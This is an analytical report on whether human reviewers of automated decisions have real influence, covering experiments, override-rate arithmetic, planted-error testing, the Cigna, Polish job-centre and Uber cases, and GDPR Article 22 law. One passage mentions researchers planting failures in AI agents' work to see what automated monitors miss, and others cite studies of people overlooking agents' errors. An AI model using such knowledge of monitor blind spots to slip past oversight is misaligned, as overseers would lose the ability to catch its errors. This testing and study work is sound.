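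Yurrita and colleagues' results suggest that a decision-maker's warmth does little to make people think the process fair. The civil servant raised the average benevolence rating from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, so participants still saw the decision-maker as rather uncaring. Once the researchers controlled for ability and integrity, benevolence no longer predicted whether people thought the process fair. A one-point increase in perceived ability went with a 0.42-point increase in perceived fairness, and a one-point increase in perceived integrity went with a 0.63-point increase.

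Even those figures don't show which quality explains the civil servant's effect on fairness ratings. When Yurrita and colleagues analysed ability by itself, it accounted for the entire effect, and so did integrity when they analysed that by itself. Ability and integrity can't both be the whole explanation. Participants who liked the arrangement probably rated it highly on every question, and they answered the fairness question last, after thinking for some time about the decision-maker's qualities.

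A person's physical presence doesn't guarantee warmth either. Corti and Gillespie's participants felt less comfortable with a student who repeated a chatbot's words than with the same chatbot on a screen. The bank's customers encountered the manager only in a few reassuring sentences, so they never had to deal with an awkward pause or a puzzled look.

Yurrita and colleagues emphasize the decision-maker's profile most, by which they mean whether an AI decides alone or together with a human. They also varied whether the AI applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether its information came from a public register or from doorbell and street cameras. Neither of these two features had a clear effect of its own on perceived integrity, although they may have mattered in combination. The profile affected all three qualities. This finding is useful for deciding what to tell people about a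 system, but it doesn't explain why they want a human involved.

The experiments asked people to do different things, so there may be no single explanation. A customer about to risk €100 may want reassurance. Someone judging how a city treats a stranger may care more about whether the official is competent and honest, and an applicant who has just been accepted may enjoy a person's approval. People also tend to think they understand human decisions better than they do, which could contribute to all of these reactions.

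### Changing the label or changing the power

Nearly all of these experiments changed what people heard about the human and left the human's real power alone.

| Experiment | What participants heard about the human | What the human really did |
|---|---|---|
| Waldman and Martin (government) | A professional oversees the decision | Nothing, as the decisions were imaginary |
| Martin and Waldman (companies) | A professional oversees the decision, or a review board hears appeals | Nothing, as the decisions were imaginary |
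| Yang and colleagues (bank) | A manager makes the final decision on the advice | Bankers shaped the advice on some loans |
| Yang and colleagues (online) | A banker makes the final decision on the advice | Bankers shaped the advice for both groups |
| *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* | A human supervised the AI | Nothing that differed between groups, as the report was identical |
| Yurrita and colleagues | A civil servant decides after seeing the AI's output | Nothing, as the case was imaginary |
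| Yalcin and colleagues (country club) | A person reviewed the application | Nothing that differed between groups, as everyone was accepted |

Researchers have a good reason to do this. If the human improved the advice, people might follow it more because it was better, and the experiment would not show whether they cared about the human. The bank experiment is the most realistic in the table, and its bankers had real power. But its clearest comparison uses the four loans on which the bankers agreed with the AI, so the two groups differed there only in what they were told about where the advice came from.

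The description was true, but the customers couldn't check it. A bank whose managers only read out an AI's recommendations could give customers the same description and would probably see a similar increase, at least until somebody found out. The experiments therefore can't show that people can tell someone who only passes on results from someone with real influence.

They also provide little evidence about how people respond to a system they deal with repeatedly, because every participant had a single session. A customer who calls the same company each month may discover that its agents never change anything, and a human voice might then stop helping or even irritate her. But if an agent once fixed a mistake for her, that may make her trust the next result more than any label could.

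An experiment by Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr (2025), *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight*, comes closer to varying the human's real power. It compared workers under a human manager, an algorithmic manager, and an algorithmic manager with human oversight. The preliminary findings indicate that oversight can improve both the decisions and the workers' trust. But if both improve together, the workers may have trusted the system because its decisions were better, and might have trusted a better algorithm just as much.

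To separate the effect of an agent's power from the effect of appearing to have it, a company could vary both in its call centre. Half the agents would be able to waive a fee. The company would truthfully tell some callers whether their agent could do this and tell the others nothing about it. If callers who were told nothing accepted refusals equally well from both kinds of agent, power that nobody uses or mentions would seem to have little effect on acceptance.

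#### Attitudes from before 2025

Most of these studies measured how people felt about earlier AI. Yang and colleagues ran their field experiment a year before ChatGPT came out, and used face recognition on phones and text translation as examples to explain neural networks to the customers. Waldman and Martin's surveys and Yalcin and colleagues' studies also predate ChatGPT. Yurrita and colleagues published in 2025 but had registered their plan in late 2023.

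The experiments on investment advice are weak evidence that people have come to care less about whether a human is involved. A banker's involvement made customers 15.5 points more likely to follow advice in 2021 and online participants 7.1 points more likely in 2024, and the credibility experiment published in 2026 found no effect of the label on investments. But the settings differed in many ways, and the online participants were considerably younger than the bank's customers. Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between their two results could be chance. Repeating the 2021 experiment at the same two branches would give a much better idea of whether attitudes have changed.

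## How to test whether the human has any influence

The German bank's customers couldn't check how much influence the manager had, but someone with access to the bank's staff and records could. The fixed-output test is a good start, but a manager may formally have the power to change a result and still lack the time, information or courage to use it.

### Wagner's seven criteria

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is completely automated except that a human rubber-stamps the results. One example is a border police officer who gets tips from software that analyses passenger records. In theory the officer may ignore a tip, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because the police use the resulting searches to find out how well the software works.

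He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation:

- Time: the less time the person has for each task, the more likely it is that the process is quasi-automated.
- Qualification: the same is true the less qualified the person is for the task.
- Liability: a person who will take most of the legal blame for a failure may be there mainly to take it.
- Support: psychological and other help with draining work counts against quasi-automation.
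- Adaptation: it is a bad sign if the person has to adapt to the system instead of the system serving the person.
- Information: the person needs access to everything relevant to the decision.
- Agency: the person needs the authority to change the decision, and should actually change it regularly.

Liability differs from the rest because removing it would not give the person more influence. Surgeons, for example, have a lot of both liability and control. Heavy liability is suspicious only when the person has little power, as with Wagner's border officers, who are personally liable for searches they could hardly refuse to make.

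The list of authority, information, time and competence should also include freedom from penalties for disagreeing with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that people may leave a result in place because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. The targets that naviHealth allegedly set for its employees would have a similar effect.

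A single missing condition can make the others useless. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), suggests asking whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. It gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late. An assessor who can see that the employee had a dentist's appointment will dismiss the warning, but one who sees only the clocking-in times has no reason to disagree with it, however much authority the employer has given her.

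### When the machine consults the human

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how the human and the machine call on each other. This shows at what point a person enters the process, which working conditions don't. The paper adapts computation theory's "oracle machine", an imaginary computer that can pause, get an answer from an outside source (the oracle) and carry on. In the paper's version, the oracle is a person, who may be wrong, tired or inconsistent.

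They count only "real queries", meaning points at which different answers can lead to different results. If a route planner asks a driver whether she likes scenic roads and then ignores her answer, that isn't a real query. They use route planning to illustrate three kinds of arrangement:

- Trivial monitoring: the program works out one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it. She can stop the process but can't affect which route it produces.
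- Endpoint action: the program works out several routes and the driver picks one. There is a single real query, and her answer is the final result.
- Involved interaction: the driver and the program plan the trip together. She chooses a departure time, the program suggests some roads, she asks for fewer stops, the program recalculates, and so on.

In mathematics, a machine that consults the oracle once and outputs its answer performs a "many-one reduction", while one that can consult it any number of times performs a "Turing reduction". The difference can be mainly practical. Instead of asking the driver twenty yes-or-no questions, a program could show her a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) routes, one for each combination of answers, but she would find the questions much easier to use.

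Chiodo and colleagues don't count the power to stop a process as influence over its result. For the person affected, whether a stop changes the result depends on what happens next. If a reviewer rejects the automated refusal of a rental application and the applicant then gets the flat, the reviewer has overridden the system. If the application goes back in the queue and the same program refuses it again, the reviewer has only delayed the refusal.

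The power to stop an automated system is also of little use without time to act. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. The driver could have braked or taken the wheel at any moment, but the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the driver had been looking down for several seconds, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes in which the car had needed no help.

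Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction between the person and the machine, because each real query gives the person some insight into what the machine is doing. They also warn that a long exchange can look like real engagement but barely change the result. A description of a process can't show how people behave in it. For example, a driver may be able to choose from a list of routes but always take the first one.

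### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Wagner's agency criterion is based on behaviour, specifically whether the person regularly changes decisions. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of a system's results that the human changes. Organisations can often calculate it from records they already keep, but it can be very misleading.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 yes-or-no results, of which 300 are wrong. Reviewer A overturns half of the wrong results and 0.5 percent of the right ones. Reviewer B doesn't read the files and overturns 2 percent of all results at random.

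| | Overrides | Wrong results corrected | Right results overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Reviewer A | 199 | 150 | 49 | 199 |
| Reviewer B | 200 | 6 | 194 | 488 |

Both reviewers override about 2 percent of decisions. A removes a third of the errors, while B adds 188 new ones and does more harm than someone who approves everything. B has a lot of influence over people's lives, but it doesn't depend on their cases, so an applicant with an excellent argument has the same 2 percent chance of changing B's mind as an applicant with none.

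A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she overturns more wrong results than right ones. This system produces about 32 right results for every wrong one, so she must be more than 32 times as likely to overturn a given wrong result as a given right one. Reviewer A is 100 times as likely, but reviewer B is equally likely to overturn either, so only A reduces errors.

This becomes harder as the system improves. If only 30 of the 10,000 results were wrong, A would correct 15 of them and wrongly change about 50 correct ones, leaving 65 errors instead of 30. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing someone a home is much worse than wrongly accepting them, a reviewer who reverses a few wrongful refusals may be worth having even if they wrongly accept more people.

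Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that asking for more overrides makes a flawed algorithm look safer without fixing it, because people tend to override the wrong results. An override target would make this worse, because a reviewer whose manager expects her to change 2 percent of results can meet the target by doing what B does.

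A very low override rate is still a good reason to investigate. It could mean that the system is excellent, that the reviewer is afraid to disagree, or that nobody is reading the files.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to tell A from B is to plant errors that only the tester knows about in their ordinary work. Out of 100 planted errors, A should catch about 50 and B about two. Even ten would usually be enough, since B would miss all ten about 82 percent of the time. Telling A from a slightly better reviewer would take many more.

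The tester also needs to know how often the reviewer overturns correct results, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error. One way to estimate this is to have experts carefully check a random sample of the system's ordinary results. If the sample suggests that about 300 in 10,000 are wrong, a reviewer who catches half the planted errors has probably corrected about 150 of those. Any overrides beyond that are probably mistakes, about 49 in A's case.

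The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that review psychology papers, using 100 planted errors, ten per paper. The first errors were so basic that the AI systems caught them easily. To make good errors, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a careful reviewer would notice something important was missing. The test doesn't measure false alarms, so it couldn't expose a reviewer who objected to everything.

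A health insurer could test its reviewers by planting a refusal that looks reasonable until the reviewer opens the patient's file and finds an earlier diagnosis. This would be a better test than planting a claim for a man's pregnancy scan, which would show only whether reviewers were paying any attention. The insurer would have to remove the planted cases before sending any letters, and avoid telling reviewers when the test was happening, since they would probably be more careful than usual if they knew.

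Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such tests with checklists. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training, knows that people tend to trust machines too much and has a stop button. It is easy to use, but A and B could both pass it. Watching whether reviewers catch bad results gives much better evidence, but it requires expertise, may need repeating whenever the system or the staff change, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It also requires someone to know the right answer, which is difficult if the question is whether a decision was fair. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing where its results are unclear.

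A less intrusive method is to record when people discover each mistake. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for AI-generated research and software. Companies would note whether each defect was found during human review, afterwards, or only once the product was in use. An insurer could do the same with wrongly denied claims. But the record would omit errors that nobody found, and a company that makes appeals difficult would find fewer.

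Planted-error tests of human reviewers seem to be rare, even at companies that know the method well. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Apollo Research, a research organisation, has planted failures in AI agents' work to see what the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. No one had published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

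### Fifty-eight seconds per case

Time per case is much easier to measure. A person who has 160 hours, about a month's work, to review 10,000 results can spend an average of 58 seconds on each.

That may be enough for checking that a signature is present. But if reading a file properly takes five minutes, she can read only 1,920 files in 160 hours, or 19 percent of them. If she picks them at random and approves the rest unread, she can expect to catch at most 19 percent of the errors, even if she never misses one in a file she reads. To catch half, as A does, she would need some way to tell which files are more likely to contain errors.

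A short average time per case doesn't prove that a reviewer has no influence, unless it is too short for any real review, because she may sensibly spend more time on difficult cases. If she averages about a minute over 10,000 cases, she could spend ten seconds on each of 9,000 simple ones and about eight minutes on each of the other 1,000. An organisation should therefore look at how long she spends on the difficult cases, and whether she opens the file at all.

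### Cigna's bulk denials

Review times were that short at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal documents about its PXDX system, which compares each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off.

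Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. A former Cigna doctor said they signed in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called the claim that its doctors could reject claims without examining them "incorrect". It declined to give details. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That is fair, although a patient may still have to pay for the treatment.

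The evidence against Cigna's account of the reviews is strong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Nobody could read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors were well qualified, and rules in many states required them to use their judgment, but they had neither the time nor the information to do so. The process was quasi-automation, because a more generous doctor clicking through the same batch would have denied the same claims.

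The override rate can't be calculated from the documents, because they give only the number of denials, and it isn't clear how many claims the system approved. They also don't show how many denials were wrong. Muney maintains that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and a simple rule could be right most of the time.

At least one denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer eventually decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

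Successful appeals like his can't show how common such errors are. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand whether or not they were right.

Officials made the real decisions earlier, when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. Its officials added the test to the list after estimating that this would let Cigna refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Like a system's programmers, these officials weren't in the loop, but they had far more influence over which claims were paid than the doctors who signed the letters.

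### Unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles". About a third of them ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most kinds of help. The program calculated each person's profile from 24 answers, eight from existing records and 16 that a counsellor entered after an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile.

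Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of profiles, although 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed at least one. These figures are compatible because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 0.58 percent of 234 profiles would be one or two.

Staff probably disagreed with the program more often than they overrode it, which was once in 170 cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44 percent of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent thought the system should change. Without these figures, the override rate could mean that the program was nearly always right.

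Counsellors had the authority to change a profile, but they lacked the time and risked being penalised for it. They had to type a justification for each change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, which the ministry could inspect. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions. The following year, 69 percent took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors didn't ask some of the questions.

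But the counsellors had a lot of influence before the program produced a profile, as police officers do with VioGén. One question was what made it difficult for the person to find work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought the problem was personal hygiene. So two homeless people who gave her the same answer could get different scores.

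In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the program could make up to 16 real queries before it calculated a profile, so the process looked more like involved interaction than trivial monitoring. The override rate measured only what happened after the last query.

This influence did little to protect the unemployed. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from unemployed people, who therefore couldn't correct a counsellor's interpretation. They also had no right to appeal their profile, and some didn't know they had one.

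To measure counsellors' influence over the answers, researchers could send actors with the same life story to several job centres and compare the profiles they received. If the profiles differed, the counsellor had affected the result, although the researchers would still have to decide which profile was right. Planting wrong profiles would test only whether counsellors corrected the program. The test with actors is no longer possible in Poland, where the government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019 after the Constitutional Court ruled against it.

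### Whether people are good at oversight

A reviewer who has authority, time and a complete file may still be bad at reviewing. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require.

Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from the advice of risk-assessment programs, but often to detain people the programs recommended releasing. Many also treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

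The usual remedies don't work well. Studies have found that explaining an algorithm's results can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because organisations adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

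Green mentions an exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A judge who departs from a risk score also isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the law may require her to consider more than risk. The evidence that humans don't reliably catch a system's errors is stronger than the evidence against involving them at all.

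More recent work mostly supports Green. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, even among the experienced ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. Participants missed small but important errors when they used the existing display. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for a test.

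*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the output, and that they have to supervise the agent while it works. This resembles Chiodo and colleagues' case for involved interaction, though such supervision would take more of the reviewer's time.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies of artificial tasks. Volunteers looking for mistakes in an experiment have no supervisor to fear and no backlog, but they also have less experience and less at stake than professionals. The results could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about a real office.

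Green wants government agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. If an algorithm needs a large number of overrides, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. At Cigna, this would have meant examining the list of approved tests, because even with more time, the doctors would have had to catch any mistakes in the list one patient at a time.

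He also sees promise in having people decide provisionally before they see the algorithm's answer, as the German bank's advisers did with each loan. This would also make a reviewer's influence easier to measure. An organisation that kept her answers from before and after she saw the system's could count how often she disagreed at first, how often she then gave in, and how often she should have held firm.

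## How the law treats a person who only passes a result on

In the EU, people have special rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, and an organisation can't remove those rights by having an employee announce the result. Britain and California have similar rules but set different thresholds for human involvement. An organisation may have to prove to a judge how much influence its reviewers have, even if it has never tested this.

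### Article 22 and the token human

Much of this law comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

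An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee genuinely takes part in making the decision. If the decision was automated, an employee who reconsiders it afterwards provides one of the safeguards. An employee who only passes the result on does neither, although the affected person may think the employee is doing both.

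Under joint guidelines that the European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatic profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as "solely" automated, although a literal reading of that word would exempt any decision in which somebody pressed a button. Oversight counts as human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

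The guidelines and the fixed-output test lead to the same conclusion about a relay, but they can differ for someone with limited power. The housing clerk who may refer doubtful cases to a supervisor passes the fixed-output test. However, if the clerk doesn't refer a case, nobody with the authority to change the decision has considered it, so the decision is probably still automated under the guidelines.

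These rights are of little use to people who don't know about them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Someone who knows about the right may still not use it if she thinks the employee on the phone made the decision.

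### SCHUFA and the bank that followed the score

The guidelines are easiest to apply when one organisation runs the program and employs the human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, instead calculates scores and sends them to banks, which decide whether to lend. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether SCHUFA could leave responsibility for the decision to the bank.

A lender denied credit to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score. The consumer asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and demanded that it erase some of the data. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and said its customers made the decisions. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse took no further action, so the consumer went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision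 under Article 22.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions in Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The difficulty in the SCHUFA case was whether a score is a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include the result of a calculation. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

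The CJEU also worried about a gap in the law, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could tell the consumer that it had decided nothing and owed no explanation. The bank couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that, under the ruling, the credit agency as well as the lender has to comply with Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

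The ruling makes the bank employee's role much less important. A consumer no longer has to show that the employee signed the refusal without really considering it, because the agency had already made the decision she is challenging.

How strongly a lender must draw on a score is less clear. Suppose a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores are too low. Its loan officers may never open the files, or they may read every file carefully and agree with the score 990 times. The CJEU's reasoning seems to cover both cases, because the bank almost always refuses the loan. How often the bank follows the score is therefore a poor test of whether the officers are doing their jobs, and an override rate is a poor test for the same reason. It is a better test of whether the consumer needs an explanation from the agency, which she does in both cases.

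The consumer had not yet won because, as Michalsons explains, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. Later rulings have strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a contract, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that had run automatic credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

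### Uber's risk team

The SCHUFA case could be decided without establishing what the bank's employees actually did. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to consider that question about Uber's employees when it ruled on 4 April 2023 in the case of four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud, described in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber had permanently closed the drivers' accounts and ended their contracts. Its messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud.

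Uber said that humans had made these decisions. Its software checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of an operational risk team then took the final step. On paper, the team did much more than pass on the software's findings, because its protocols also required it to analyse other facts and circumstances.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021, but the appeal court did not. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had based its decisions about the three drivers solely on automated processing.

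The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

The interview is decent evidence, because it gave somebody at Uber a chance to learn something that wasn't in the software's data. But it doesn't show that anyone used what they learned, since a person who only passes results on could also interview a driver and then close the account regardless. Uber could have made a stronger case with records of drivers whom the software had flagged and the team had cleared. If the team never cleared anybody, its protocols would have made little difference to the drivers.

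The court put the burden on the organisation, which makes sense because a driver can't find out what happened in Kraków. The three drivers also won the right to information about the automated decisions. Uber had refused to provide any, arguing that fraudsters and competitors could exploit it, but the court found that Uber hadn't justified withholding all of it. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

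#### Ola's scores

The court ruled in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. British drivers had asked Ola for their personal data and information about their "earning profile", a "fraud probability score" and how it assigned trips. They wanted to know whether automated decisions were affecting their work.

Ola had already lost part of the case in the District Court, which ordered it to reveal the logic behind a fully automated decision. This was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to this information (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case, the appeal court applied the same standard as in Uber's case, that human oversight must be meaningful and not a token act. It held that Ola had been wrong to reject the drivers' requests, and that the information had to be complete enough for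 a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

The ruling shows why organisations have an incentive to claim that a human was involved. If Article 22 covers a decision, the GDPR also requires the organisation to give the affected person meaningful information about the logic behind it. That specific duty does not apply when a human made the decision, even if a program did most of the reasoning.

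#### Blocked before anyone looked

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. A human rights group had filed the original complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes "the complete absence of human intervention".

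The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* quotes a spokesperson who strongly disagreed with the decision and said the company's policies include human reviews.

Both statements could be true, because a human may have reviewed a suspension after the software imposed it. The AP counted even temporary suspensions as significant decisions, since a suspended driver can't earn through the app. A careful review a week later could restore the account, but the suspension would still have been an automated decision.

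The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human being should have "looked at" these decisions first. The AP's own draft guidance requires more than looking. It calls for assessors who have real authority and overrule the algorithm when warranted.

### A presumption of automation

In its 2025 report, the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists as a mistake the assumption that "there is no automated decision-making if there is a human supervising the system". If someone accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even when that person has the final say.

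One of its examples comes from Durham, England, where police began using a program called HART in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers decided whether a suspect went into custody or a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the program's rating.

The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is automated where staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This means treating the system as if it ran without a human and then adding effective oversight, which an officer's signature alone would not provide.

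The EDPS report is a regulator's advice on good practice, not a new rule. The EDPS states that it is offering no legal interpretation and is not claiming that every program that makes recommendations is making decisions. Still, its presumption is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA and Uber. In all three, what usually happens after the machine produces a result matters more than how the organisation describes the human's job.

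Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows why a job description is a poor guide to what an employee actually does. Software compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax records and generated debt notices when they didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS says they could in theory override them. Many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

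### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual's right with conditions under which organisations may make decisions by automated means alone. An organisation could automate a decision it needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

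The proposal would do little to help an organisation that wanted to present someone who only passes on results as the decision-maker. Its decisions would still be solely automated, but the organisation could justify them more easily.

The proposed changes to Article 22 are not yet law. In March 2026 a draft circulated in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, that appeared to drop them. EDRi welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The original Article 22 still applies in December 2026 and may survive the reform unchanged.

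### Britain, California and the AI Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision resulted from profiling.

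The consequences have changed more than the test. British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the affected person and let her comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. Such regulations could remove a lot of uncertainty, but a government could also use them to approve fairly superficial reviews.

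British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit. The British wording gives them reason to look at the person who takes the final decision, and so perhaps at the bank's employee instead of the agency's score.

California's rules are more specific about what the employee must do. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Technology falls outside the rules if a human is involved, and for that the human must meet three conditions:

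- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

In an earlier and much broader draft, from November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed also covering technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. This would have come close to SCHUFA's "draws strongly" test. The agency dropped this wording after businesses objected, so a decision now falls outside the rules if the reviewer relies heavily on a score but also really analyses the rest of the file.

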